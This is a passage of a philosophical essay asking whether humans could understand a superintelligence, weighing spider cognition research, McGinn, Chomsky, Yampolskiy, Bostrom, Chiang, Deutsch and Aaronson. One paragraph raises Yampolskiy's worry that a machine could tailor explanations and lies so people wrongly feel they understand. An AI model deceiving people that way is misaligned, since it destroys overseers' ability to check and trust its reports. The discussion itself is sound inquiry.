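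If the spiders had been guessing, about 133 would have chosen correctly. The result doesn't seem limited to one species. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, a 2023 review, describes a similar test on fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spiders, all of which chose correctly more often than chance. In an earlier design, described in *Scene analysis in the natural environment*, the prey sat on one of two trays at the end of bent metal rods. The spiders surveyed the scene from a pedestal and then walked to the correct rod, even when it was in the opposite direction from the prey. The spider may only pick out and remember where the correct path starts, rather than picture the whole route. That would fit the 2023 review's observation that the spiders seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. Even this would be a plan of sorts,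 which the spider carries out without seeing its goal.

Another experiment tested whether *Portia africana* remembers how many prey it has seen. The spider looked at a group of prey from one tower, then climbed down and went up a second tower. While the second tower blocked its view, the experimenters put back either the same number of prey or a different number. They then recorded whether the spider crossed a final ramp to reach the prey. Spiders were less likely to cross when the number had changed between one and either two, three or four, or between two and either three, four or six. Changes between three and either four or six made no significant difference, and neither did changing the size or arrangement of the prey while keeping the number the same. So *Portia* seems to distinguish one, two and many, and to remember which it saw for up to 21 minutes.

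This is impressive for an animal whose brain would fit on the head of a pin, but it isn't arithmetic. *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, a 2021 review of the methods, notes that animals can respond to unexpected quantities without an abstract concept of number. Cross and colleagues suggest that *Portia* keeps a separate memory of each prey item and compares these memories with what it sees later. A person who couldn't count could do the same with the faces of three friends.

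In the most interesting experiment for the comparison, the spider faced a problem it would probably never meet in nature. The experimenters put it on a small island in a tray of water, with a ring of dry land around the island. It could leave by leaping into the water and swimming the rest of the way, or by swimming the whole way. The experimenters chose at random which method would work. Using a plastic scoop, they made waves that helped the spider across if it chose that method and pushed it back if it chose the other. Spiders of seven species tended to repeat a method that had worked and to switch after one that had failed. All seven hunt by trying out signals on other spiders' webs. Two related species that don't hunt this way showed no sign of solving the problem.

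Cross and colleagues conclude that skill at one kind of trial and error had carried over to another. The same happened within a single species in the Philippines. *Portia* from a rainforest with many kinds of prey used more trial and error, both on webs and in the island test, than *Portia* from a pine forest with fewer kinds.

So Eiseley's remark that the spider was "circumscribed by spider ideas" is too strict for at least some spiders. His choice of an orb spider also favored his point, because she lived by touch, whereas a jumping spider has excellent eyesight and would at least have seen the pencil. The first premise still holds, however, because a spider that plans a detour around a tray of water has no notion of what an experiment is, or that it is in one.

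### Webs and neurons

Some biologists think we underestimate spiders if we count only what happens in their brains. In *Extended spider cognition* (2017), Hilton Japyassú and Kevin Laland propose that a web is part of how a spider thinks. KQED's *Is a Spider's Web a Part of Its Mind?* explains that the web and the spider's behaviour affect each other, so the web can process some information and leave the brain free for other tasks, such as catching prey. For example, a spider doesn't have to remember every thread it has spun, only its last few steps.

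Whether this counts as thinking depends partly on the definition. Japyassú defines cognition broadly, as information processing that helps an animal survive, and he says the traditional definition excludes anything outside human experience. By his definition, the web Eiseley touched with his pencil was part of the spider's mind, but it did not help her work out what had touched it.

Nobody has counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain, but Cross and colleagues report estimates in only the tens of thousands even for much larger spiders. A human brain has 85 billion, around a million times as many. A single human neuron can have tens of thousands of connections, about as many as a spider has neurons. Spiders can't evolve ever smaller neurons to make up the difference, because a neuron below a certain size stops working. Cross and colleagues also cite a suggestion that the difference in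 number makes the brains work differently. A primate brain can pass signals around loops that involve huge populations of neurons, and nothing in a spider's brain works on that scale.

But more neurons don't always bring more understanding. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, points out that an African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human. Cross and colleagues give a much lower figure, 100 billion, but that is still more than humans have, and elephants don't understand more than we do.

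### Which shortcoming matters

The spider differs from us in at least two ways that might explain why it doesn't understand a library. Its brain is tiny, and it has no language, no explanations and no culture that builds up over generations.

One possible reason a spider can't understand human culture is that its brain is too small, with only tens of thousands of cells. If so, the comparison may well extend to us, because our brains of 85 billion cells are also limited and might rule out other ideas. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the human brain "an extremely specific and limited organ". The limits he lists include the number of cells, the energy they use, the speed at which they communicate and how much they can remember. He adds that possible artificial systems would be free of some or all of these limits.

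Now suppose the spider's problem is that it has no language or culture. A baby born 20,000 years ago would have grown up without calculus, but the same baby, raised and schooled today, could probably learn it at seventeen like anyone else. The brain would be the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what other people had already worked out and could explain. The philosopher Levy (2016) argues in *The Earthling's secret weapon* that this cumulative culture gives humans their intellectual power. On this view, a superintelligence might have much more accumulated knowledge than we do, but we would at least have the language and culture needed to learn from it.

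Levy extends this idea, arguing that because people think better together when they bring different ideas, even machines with greater intellectual powers than ours would have a reason to want us around as contributors. This argument works only if we have something to contribute, and we would not if machines were as far beyond us intellectually as we are beyond spiders.

Brain size and culture are connected, so they aren't rival explanations. The biologist Nathan Morehouse says in the University of Cincinnati's *There once was a biologist who talked to spiders* (2025) that if he read a poem to a spider, the spider could hear it. No one thinks the spider would come to understand poetry if he read to it every day. So a lack of teaching can't be the only obstacle. The spider can't take in what we would teach, presumably because its brain is too small or the wrong kind. Defenders of the comparison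 are right that spiders lack language because their capacity is limited.

But this doesn't show that the comparison extends to us. If a small brain matters because it rules out language, it keeps the spider below a threshold that we have already crossed. We would be in the same position only if there were a second threshold, with an ability above it as far beyond language as language is beyond plucking a web. Defenders can't say what that ability would be, though they can fairly reply that a spider couldn't say what language is either. This reply shows only that a second threshold is possible, but the argument requires that one exists.

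Cross and colleagues use a scheme from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that makes the first threshold easier to see. It sorts imaginary creatures by how they solve problems:

- Darwinian creatures are born with their solutions.
- Skinnerian creatures learn by trying things and seeing what happens.
- Popperian creatures try things out in their heads first.
- Gregorian creatures also use "mind tools", above all language.

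Cross and colleagues argue that *Portia* is a Popperian creature, which would put it just one level below Gregorian creatures like us, the highest level in the scheme. Someone who believes in a second threshold would say we just can't see the fifth level. A skeptic would say mind tools can keep improving without a fifth kind of creature.

A spider's web, like writing, is a kind of tool for thinking, but it doesn't enable the spider to understand human culture. A web can record where its threads are and how tight they are, while writing can record anything people can put into words or symbols, including what the writer doesn't understand. Writing therefore helps with at least some of the limits on Carlsmith's list. For example, nobody can hold a 500-page proof in their head, but a mathematician can check it a page at a time and write down what she has established so far.

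Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people won't be able to understand advanced AI even if it explains itself. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he says that a superintelligence's explanation may be too long for anyone to survey or too complex to understand. He also says that a concept might require an IQ above 250, which no one has ever scored. More time or more readers would help with length, so that is a difference in degree. Complexity is a better candidate for a difference in kind. The appeal to IQ adds little, because an IQ score only compares people with other people, and we can't infer from it which concepts someone with a score of 250 could grasp that others couldn't.

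His more worrying point is that a machine could tailor both its explanations and its lies to what a particular person can follow. The person would then feel that they understood when they didn't. Of these arguments, this one comes closest to describing the spider's unawareness, and it doesn't require any concept that humans can't grasp.

### Who built whom

People have a kind of access to AI that no spider has ever had to a human, because people are building it. Engineers choose what an AI system learns from and how to test it, and they can run the same system a thousand times to see what it does. But building a system doesn't mean understanding it. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, an interview with the journalist Yascha Mounk, the writer Robert Wright notes that the founders of AI expected to describe human thought precisely and then program it into machines.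 Engineers instead managed to make capable systems without understanding how the brain works.

Recursive self-improvement would also weaken the human builders' advantage with each generation. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain compares the successive systems to a line of descendants. He says that somebody has to decide what "better" means, and that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition. After a few generations, the descendants could be very different from the AI that people made. He adds that this shows how hard it would be to start such a process.

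The other difference is that today's leading systems learn from human writing. If a spider had somehow developed its mind by reading everything in the library, we would expect it to understand the library rather well, and we might expect to understand the spider. Wright thinks these systems are "a lot like the human mind" in their core functions, though he allows that not everyone in the field agrees. In 2015, before companies built their leading systems by first training them to predict human text, Muehlhauser wrote that the first machines with general intelligence would probably be very alien, because imitating human psychology in detail was not the quickest way to build them. He thought a machine could be quite human if engineers copied a human brain or deliberately designed it to be human-like. Machines trained first on human text might still become less like us if they later learned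 mostly from their own experiments.

*Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper on what to expect from machines with general intelligence, argues that we understand why a spider spins a web because we are animals too, with many of the same needs and dangers and similar evolved drives. An AI wouldn't face the same dangers, and it wouldn't age or have family ties as animals do. It might know every word we have for hunger without ever having been hungry. But shared biology isn't enough for understanding, since spiders have as much in common with us as we have with them, yet they don't understand us.

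### Does the comparison need only one shared feature?

Defenders of the comparison can accept all these differences and reply that no analogy matches in every respect. Their argument needs only one similarity, that a limited mind encounters the products of a far less limited one.

An analogy can support a conclusion even when the two things compared have little in common, as long as they share the feature the conclusion depends on. Miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas affects the birds first. Miners differ from canaries in almost every way, but both breathe, and we know that breathing the gas kills the canary. A canary's death was therefore reason enough for the miners to leave.

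A spider has fewer neurons than we do, has no language, can't ask questions and can't learn from anything its ancestors discovered. Any of these might be enough to keep it from understanding a book, and we don't know which one does. Urban's chimpanzee is a better comparison because it is a close relative of ours with a large brain and can learn a good deal from other chimpanzees, though it still can't ask what a skyscraper is for or understand the answer.

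To separate the causes, we would need an animal that has language, asks for explanations and builds on what earlier generations knew, but still can't understand some other mind. Humans are the only species we know of with those abilities, and the comparison was supposed to establish whether there are minds humans can't understand.

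## The case that a far greater mind would be closed to us

Some arguments for limits on human thought start from how minds form concepts, how long an accurate explanation has to be, or problems that nobody can solve piece by piece. They don't depend on how much we resemble spiders. If any of them is right, people could have language, books and patient teachers and still fail to understand a superintelligence.

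### Cognitive closure

Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if that mind can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey can grasp some things that a rat can't, but it presumably can't grasp what an electron is. This is a limit of the monkey's mind, and it doesn't make electrons less real or mysterious in themselves.

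McGinn's most useful example is an imaginary creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. The philosopher David Hume thought human minds work this way. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but that a creature could have such a mind, and perhaps dogs do. It could never form the concept of an atom, because it could never perceive one. It might still notice that wood burns and stone doesn't, and wonder why, but it would never understand the reason, because the correct answer involves things it can't think about.

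Unlike the spider in the library, this creature knows it is missing something, so McGinn's kind of closure supports a milder conclusion than the spider comparison does.

McGinn believes we are already in the creature's position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must produce consciousness, because the alternative is a miracle. We could look for that property by examining our own experience or by studying the brain, but he thinks we won't find it either way. Looking inward shows us a pain, for example, but not how the pain depends on nerve cells. He adds an argument about bats, which navigate by echoes. A full theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences, so anyone who understood the theory would know what those experiences are like. But no human can know that, any more than someone blind from birth can know what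 it is like to see red, so it seems we can't understand such a theory.

The weak point is the step from understanding the theory to knowing what the experience is like. A doctor who has never had a migraine can understand a good deal about what causes one. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that an answer might be psychologically closed to us without being closed in McGinn's stronger sense. We might be unable to picture the answer, or never find it satisfying, but still be able to state and use it. Physicists routinely calculate with curved four-dimensional space-time, for example, though nobody can picture it.

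It is also hard to tell a question we can never answer from one that is only difficult. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought we would never have a true science of matter, because our ideas of matter depend so heavily on our senses. McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong, and calls our long failure to explain consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

If a superintelligence used concepts that are closed to us, we couldn't come up with its ideas ourselves or follow explanations that relied on those concepts. We might still be able to predict what it would do and check its results. People can predict that a bat will swerve around a wire without knowing what the echo is like to the bat. Hume's imaginary creature couldn't follow a chemistry lesson, but if a chemist told it that a mixture would explode, it could check the prediction by watching from a safe distance.

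### Problems, mysteries and bounded minds

McGinn took much of this view from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who divides questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. The chapter *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021) explains the division with Chomsky's analogy between science and language. Chomsky thinks children learn to speak quickly because they have built-in expectations about what grammars can be like. The same expectations would make it hard for them to learn a language with a very different grammar. If people also have a built-in "science-forming faculty", it might lead them quickly to some theories and never to others.

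Chomsky suggests that scientists' convergence on a theory would be a sign of such a faculty, but they might also converge because the evidence for the theory is good. And an adult with a written grammar might be able to work out the strange language slowly, as a puzzle, even if no child could pick it up. The built-in expectations would then determine what we learn easily rather than what we can learn at all.

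Chomsky has also described mysteries more modestly, as questions that are as obscure today as when people first asked them, and he said that his sorting was partly a matter of judgement. Someone could still answer such a question next year. *Cognitive closure (philosophy)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, attributes to him the claim that matters most for superintelligence, which is that a species with a different cognitive structure might find some of our hardest problems trivial.

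In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) calls the general idea epistemic boundedness, which he defines as the thesis that internal constraints limit the kinds of problems people can solve, and therefore the kinds of things they can know. The book is better known for its claim that parts of the mind, such as those for perception and language, are specialised systems, or modules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), evolutionary psychologists have since argued that far more of the mind is modular than Fodor believed, though they define a module less strictly. Fodor wanted to keep the question of boundedness separate from that of modularity, and he was right to, because even a mind without modules would have some structure that might limit it.

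Fodor's definition is about solving problems, so it bears most directly on whether we could reach a superintelligence's ideas unaided. Plenty of people can follow a proof they could never have found. People also borrow concepts from experts. Most of us use the word "electron" though we know little about electrons, and we rely on physicists for the rest. We could borrow a superintelligence's words in the same way and even get correct answers with them, though we might understand very little of what they meant.

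The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be properties we can never grasp. As McGinn reports it, Nagel starts from realism, the view that what exists doesn't depend on what we can think of. If realism is true, we have no guarantee that everything real will fit human concepts. The argument allows for closure but gives no example of it. Nagel was more hopeful than McGinn about consciousness, and suggested that we might invent an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experience that would make it easier to connect with physics.

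### From animal limits to ours

McGinn says that minds are biological products, as bodies are, and come in different shapes and sizes. The reasoning behind this view is roughly:

1. Every other animal we know of has a mind with limits set by its biology.
2. The human mind is also a product of biology.
3. So the human mind has limits set by its biology.

In *the intelligence trap*, Pinto argues that just as an ape will never play chess, there could be a game that we could never play, or wouldn't even recognise as a game. The inference is reasonable, and anyone who rejects it has to explain why humans are an exception, as supporters of the universality thesis try to do.

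The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because it leaves open where the limits are. Perhaps only experiences like the bat's are closed to us, which would hardly matter to an engineer trying to understand a power station designed by a machine. McGinn's safest example is perception, since no species can perceive everything. But people can't see radio waves, and we still have an excellent theory of them, partly because we built instruments that detect them. So a biological limit on what we can perceive need not limit what we can understand.

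McGinn compares the claim that we can know everything with the same claim about Cro-Magnons, who lived in Europe tens of thousands of years ago. He means the claim about Cro-Magnons to sound absurd. But they belonged to our species, and they probably lacked our accumulated knowledge rather than the ability to understand it.

The inference also doesn't show that a machine would get past our limits. Its design and training may close some ideas to it too, so it might understand some things we can't and miss others that we can understand. Some questions may be closed to every mind. Horgan (2026), in *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, notes that novelists and Freeman Dyson have assumed that superintelligent minds will go beyond what we can understand. He guesses that even a godlike computer would fail to explain why anything exists. He bases this on a drug trip he had in 1981,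 which is weak evidence, but the possibility is reasonable.

Pinto raises the further difficulty that building a mind greater than ours might be beyond our intelligence, in which case we would never meet such a machine. However, engineers already build systems they don't understand, so being unable to understand a greater mind might not prevent us from building one.

The argument from human limits to an incomprehensible superintelligence needs two more premises. The superintelligence would have to form concepts that we can't, and it would have to use them in the work we want to understand.

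### Accurate explanations and short ones

Yampolskiy's main argument doesn't depend on either of these premises. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that advanced AI would make some decisions that are unexplainable and some that are incomprehensible. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it.

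His example is a system that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. If it reports all hundred facts and every weight in its neural network, the applicant learns nothing useful. If it reports only the two most important facts, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the result.

Suppose the bank weighs a million facts, each counting one point for or against the loan, and the applicant gets it because 500,600 are for it and 499,400 are against. An accurate explanation would list every fact, and at one fact a second, eight hours a day, she would need about seven working weeks to read it. A short explanation might list ten facts in her favour. All ten would be true, but the bank could have found ten equally good ones for somebody it turned down, and she would have got the loan without them.

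Each addition in this example is easy enough for a child, but there are too many for a person to follow. Real neural networks are even harder to follow because they combine facts, so a high salary might count for more at one age than at another. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and reading one pair a second without sleeping would take a person nearly 16,000 years.

But the example depends on every fact having the same weight. If ten facts put the applicant 60,000 points ahead, and all the others together could shift the score by at most 50,000, those ten facts settle the decision and the short explanation is good. Sometimes a good summary exists even when no single item matters much. Nobody could list the movements of all the air molecules in a tyre, but a mechanic only needs to know the pressure. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore a serious problem only for decisions that have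 no good summary.

He tries to prove that such decisions must exist by treating an explanation as a compressed copy of the system and its data. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Such a method can shorten fewer than one in 500 strings by ten digits or more.

The mathematics is correct, but I don't think it shows much about explanations.

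Strings that can't be compressed much are mostly random, while a system that has learned to predict who will repay a loan has presumably found patterns. An explanation also doesn't have to reproduce the whole system. If a bridge collapses because of one cracked bolt, engineers can explain the collapse without describing the other bolts.

Almost no explanation that people give one another is completely accurate. Yampolskiy points out that most people can't explain how they recognise a face. If his argument applies to people as well as to machines, then we already live with unexplainable minds, and the important question is how much their short explanations leave out.

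He also says the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it is correct, such as a demonstration that a queen sacrifice forces checkmate. Many decisions, including those about loans, have no such proof, but the bank can check the system's record by seeing how many borrowers repay.

Yampolskiy's argument mainly gives reason to doubt that we could follow a superintelligence's explanations. It gives less reason to doubt that we could check its results, unless they come too late. If a machine proposed a fifty-year climate plan, people would have to decide whether to begin before seeing the results, and they might have to rely mostly on its explanation.

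Yampolskiy also argues from the difference in memory capacity. People can hold about seven items in mind, while a machine might hold a trillion. He compares this with the theory of computation, in which simple machines can't recognise some patterns that more complex machines can. For example, a machine with a fixed amount of memory can't tell whether every opening bracket in an arbitrarily long string has a matching closing one. But he concedes that people with infinite time would in theory belong to the same class as a superintelligence, so on his account the gap is an enormous difference of degree.

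### Gaps that speed would not close

Bostrom has two main reasons for thinking that quality superintelligence is possible, and so that minds can differ in ways other than speed or number.

The first comes from other animals. Elephants have large brains, ants live in large, orderly societies, and some chimpanzees have had intensive training from human teachers, yet none of them has anything like human language. People in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers do have it. He concludes that our achievements depend largely on how our brains are organised, so a chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would still not be a person.

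His second reason comes from differences between people. People with congenital amusia can't hum or recognise a simple tune, though their minds otherwise work normally. Their situation is closer to ours than any animal's is, because they have language, teachers and a culture full of music, and still miss something other people find easy. If everyone had amusia, we might never have suspected there was anything to miss. Bostrom suggests that other talents are possible that no human has, and that a new one as valuable as language would make us superintelligent.

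He illustrates such a talent by comparing it with human vision. Recognising a chair across a room takes a huge amount of computation, but it feels effortless because part of the brain specialises in vision. A machine could have equally specialised equipment for programming or business strategy. It might notice a flaw in a million lines of code as easily as we notice that a chair is missing a leg.

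This is the best case for a difference in kind, but it mostly concerns reaching ideas unaided. Once the machine has pointed out the flaw, a programmer can look at the line and run the corrected program. Someone with amusia can check whether two printed scores contain the same tune by comparing them note by note, without hearing what her friends hear.

Bostrom also says that the problems that might require a quality superintelligence would have many interdependent parts, and that nobody could verify the steps of a solution separately. Suppose a machine proposes a thousand changes to an economy, and each does harm unless all the others are in place. Economists couldn't test the changes one at a time, and by Bostrom's figures a person can keep only four or five things in mind at once. This is a reason to doubt that people could check a superintelligence's work in advance. They could still try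 the whole plan if they could tolerate its failure.

His other example is less worrying. An office of hack writers probably couldn't produce Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, however many it employed, which shows that numbers are a poor substitute for talent. But many people who could never have written the novel have read it with pleasure, so the example doesn't show that the work of a greater talent would be closed to us.

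A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* questioned how much having more people helps in any field. Athens in the fourth century BC probably had only a few hundred intellectuals, yet one of them was Aristotle. There may be thousands of times as many trained composers now as in the eighteenth century, but we don't have a thousand Mozarts. The commenter blamed the way new work is spread and rewarded in science and the arts, while others replied that earlier generations had made the easier discoveries. Either explanation could be right without any gap in quality of mind, so the shortage of Mozarts doesn't show whether such gaps exist.

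A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out every step of a superintelligence's program by hand, which is an important point for supporters of the universality thesis. But she might write down the final answer without understanding it any better than when she started.

### Scientists who can only interpret

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined what it would be like to understand a greater mind only in part. His one-page story in the journal *Nature*, "Catching Crumbs from the Table" (Chiang 2000), takes the form of an editorial from the future. He renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" for a collection in 2002 (Black Gate, *Birthday Reviews*).

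The greater minds in the story are "metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before their brains began to form. They share their findings by digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains can't use. Human journals print translations of these findings that puzzle even the most brilliant readers, and no human has submitted original research for 25 years. Many scientists have left the field. The rest practise hermeneutics, interpreting the metahumans' work.

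Some of them decipher metahuman publications. Experiments recently confirmed one reading of papers on tissue compatibility that came out ten years earlier. Others take metahuman devices apart to find out what physical principles they use. A third group observes metahuman laboratories from a distance and argues about the neutrinos coming from a giant collider under the Gobi Desert. They detect these neutrinos with a portable metahuman device they don't understand either.

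The scientists have lost some kinds of understanding and kept others. They can't arrive at the metahumans' ideas on their own, and they can follow explanations only partly and years late. They can't say what the collider is for, so they would presumably struggle to predict what the metahumans will build next. But they can still check some results by experiment and use devices they can't explain. Unlike the spider, they also know what has happened to them.

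4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a blog post comparing the story with real research, calls this way of doing science "oddly familiar". Chiang's story is fiction and can't show that any mind is closed to us, but it shows that partial understanding could be worth having. Its narrator thinks that human researchers may notice applications that metahumans overlook, because metahumans have little reason to share human concerns. One such application is a treatment that would gradually raise an ordinary adult to the metahumans' level.

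These scientists have some advantages that people might not have with a superintelligence. The metahumans keep publishing, leave their devices where humans can study them, and don't compete with humans. If the metahumans stopped publishing, the scientists who decipher their papers would have nothing new to read.

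## The case that human understanding has no fixed ceiling

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything a superintelligence could. He took the central idea of this universality thesis from the theory of computing. Barnum (2012), in a review of the book, calls Deutsch's idea of a universal quantum computer a major and lasting contribution to science. If Deutsch is right, a machine could think much faster than we do and remember far more, but it could not think in a way that we can't.

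### Universal explainers

One of Deutsch's examples of universality is the way we write numbers. The Romans needed new symbols as their numbers got bigger, so some numbers were always too large for the symbols they had. Ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write any whole number. No later system can write more whole numbers, although it might write them more compactly.

Computers became universal in a similar way. A pocket calculator can perform only the operations its makers built into it, but a general-purpose computer can run any program. Given enough time and memory, an old laptop can compute anything a supercomputer can.

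Deutsch's argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that a physical object can, given enough time and memory. Brains and superintelligent machines are physical objects.
2. People can follow any program step by step, using paper or computers for whatever they can't hold in their heads.
3. People can also create explanations.
4. So, given enough time and memory, people can understand anything that has an explanation.

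The third step matters because the first two may apply to animals that understand very little. In a forum thread DragonGod started about whether there is anything people can't learn, someone mentions the common objection that an ant is also a universal computer in theory. The reply is that universal learning depends on the software a brain runs, and an ant's brain doesn't run the right kind.

For Deutsch, the right kind is whatever lets people create explanations. *Book Review*, a blogger's summary of his book, begins with his claim that all progress comes from good explanations. The ancient Greeks blamed winter on a goddess's grief, but they could have blamed a different god with a different grievance. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because nobody can change its details without spoiling it. It also implies that Australia has summer when Greece has winter. Deutsch thinks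 people find explanations by guessing, often about things they can't see, and then looking for faults in their guesses. Our ideas would therefore not be limited by our senses, unlike the ideas of McGinn's imaginary creature.

Deutsch also argues that if we lack the speed or memory to understand something that a greater mind understands, computers can supply them. He thinks that claiming any other obstacle amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation. The blog Psybertron quotes him calling the idea of beings who are to us as we are to animals "a belief in the supernatural".

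That inference seems hasty, because one physical mind might be able to form an explanation that another can't, and nothing about this would be supernatural. Deutsch could answer that any explanation is information, which we can store and process like any other information. But his argument would then depend on processing an explanation being the same as understanding it.

According to the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch sees no difference in kind between a person and a true AI, and he thinks that programs which get better at pretending to think are not getting closer to thinking. On this view, a machine that couldn't create explanations would fall short of us, and one that could would be a faster version of the same kind of thinker.

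This argument requires the ability to create explanations to be all or nothing. In the thread, a skeptic asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, then 80, then 90, and where the boundary is. If the ability comes in degrees, a machine might have more of it than the cleverest person. A defender could reply that all these people create explanations when they work out why a kettle won't boil, and that they differ only in speed, memory and interest. That is plausible for simple problems like the kettle, but it is harder to test for quantum physics, because we can't give anyone a thousand years to try.

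Another participant notes that, by evolutionary standards, our ancestors built civilizations almost as soon as they were clever enough. We may therefore be about as stupid as a species can be and still build a civilization. DragonGod's side can accept this because, in the analogy with numbers, the first system that could represent every whole number was already as universal as any later one. Someone else in the thread objects that such a system may still be unable to represent fractions. A mind could likewise be universal for one range of ideas and still miss others.

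### History in slow motion

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar conclusion in his 2008 blog post *The Singularity Is Far*. He wrote that he had "real trouble" with the notion that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs, and compared it to a mistake people could make about computers. A vending machine's controller has a small, fixed memory and can do vastly less than a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. As far as anyone knows, no machine is as far beyond the Turing machine as the Turing machine is beyond the vending machine, though it would be natural to expect one. Above a certain threshold, machines can all simulate one another and differ only in speed. Aaronson concluded that the most we should expect is a point after which we could understand history only "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

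Aaronson made the claim more precise when a reader asked him about the intelligence explosion. In his 2012 blog post *Enough with Bell's Theorem. New topic*, he first says that he can't see any mathematical barrier to a machine that makes itself smarter, since even simple programs can rewrite themselves and simulate more complicated ones. In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, he also saw no reason to believe that the human brain is the limit of intelligence. So he accepts that self-improvement could make machines far more intelligent than us, and denies only that we would then be like a spider trying to understand human culture.

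He conjectures that for every possible AI there is some number k such that a reasonably intelligent person could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran k times more slowly. He says k might be something like 10^20. At that rate, one second of the machine's thought would take about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

The conjecture has two premises. One is the Church-Turing thesis, which Aaronson takes to mean that any universal machine can simulate any other. The other, which he calls the "human computer thesis," is that any sufficiently careful and intelligent person can learn to carry out a program with pencil and paper. He jokingly sets the bar at a B-minus in his undergraduate course. Such a person could eventually work out what the AI was doing and why, if necessary by tracing every step.

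One reader doubted this because people already seem to differ in kind. Someone with an IQ of 85, the reader argued, wouldn't write like Shakespeare however much time they had, except by trying every possible combination of letters. Aaronson replied that tracing a program is slow in a different way from trying every combination. There are about 4 × 10^28 ways to fill twenty spaces with letters and blanks, and each extra space multiplies that number by 27. Each extra step in a program adds only one more step to trace.

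Aaronson admits in *On being wrong about AI* (2023) that he was wrong to say in 2009 that, for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years. This mistake doesn't count against his conjecture about k, which doesn't depend on when AI arrives.

### Executing is not grasping

Aaronson's argument is weakest where it moves from simulating a machine to understanding it. One commenter on his post wrote that if he simulated a neural network by hand, he couldn't make any sense of it, and that it wasn't clear there would be a "why" to find.

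Another commenter, Lou Scheffer, gave a more careful version of the objection, using the example of a standard computer routine that breaks a table of numbers into simpler parts. Many intelligent people can follow the routine line by line, but far fewer can explain how it works or predict what changing a particular line would do without running it again. This is a useful test of understanding because it separates people who have an explanation from those who have only carried out the steps.

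Scheffer's other example was high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures where physicists once thought this was impossible. These materials contain only a few kinds of atoms in a regular arrangement, and physicists believe they know the laws the atoms obey. In principle, a person could simulate a piece of such a material step by step. Yet as of 2012, thousands of very able people had worked for decades without understanding these materials. Scheffer took this as some evidence that understanding even this simple system takes more than 20,000 person-years, though he acknowledged that it doesn't show nobody will ever succeed.

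Defenders can reply that people who can trace every step of a program can also experiment on it. They can change a step, run the program again, and guess at what that step does, which is how scientists come to explain most things. On this reading, Aaronson argues that people can have access to the machine's reasoning, and Deutsch argues that they can create explanations of what they find there.

This argument works only if the machine's work has an explanation that people can use. One participant in the DragonGod thread describes general intelligence as the ability to simulate any mathematical structure, group its parts into chunks that take up little memory, and solve problems with the chunks. For example, a programmer who reads ten thousand instructions and recognizes that they sort a list can then forget the instructions and use the sorted list in a larger idea. But if the machine's work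 doesn't divide into chunks, as with a loan decision that depends on a million small facts, a person could have every step and still have no explanation.

More paper doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because a person can only think about a few of the things written on it at once. A critic of Deutsch argues in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* that a truly universal machine has infinite memory and we don't, so there is a limit to which theories we can entertain. He adds that we can't wipe our brains and reload them, so we might never escape some of their built-in structure. He also argues that the ability to run any program doesn't capture important features of what it means for a person to understand something. He concedes that AIs are finite too, though their limits might be less restrictive. The objection about memory therefore makes the gap one of degree, but a large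 enough gap could still determine which ideas a mind can have.

In the thread, someone claims that a motivated and well-equipped human can grasp anything in time, and someone else asks what a human would observe if this were false. A commenter on Aaronson's post suggested that the human would observe noise. To understand a being's behaviour, we would first have to tell that it wasn't random, and that presumably takes more memory for more complex patterns. Since brains are finite, some patterns would be too complex for us to tell apart from noise, even with infinite time. We would then be quite close to the spider's position, because we wouldn't know there was anything to understand. But the commenter thought that this applied only to people without machines, and that people with a large enough computer could find any pattern that another physical being could.

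### Notation, instruments and colleagues

Much of the disagreement about the limits of human understanding depends on whether we count what people can do with tools. Vlerick and Boudry objected to McGinn that we may be able to use an answer we can't picture. With co-authors, they also argue that the limits of an unaided brain are not the limits of people, who have notation, instruments and colleagues. Most of us can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in our heads, but we can easily do it on paper and understand each step.

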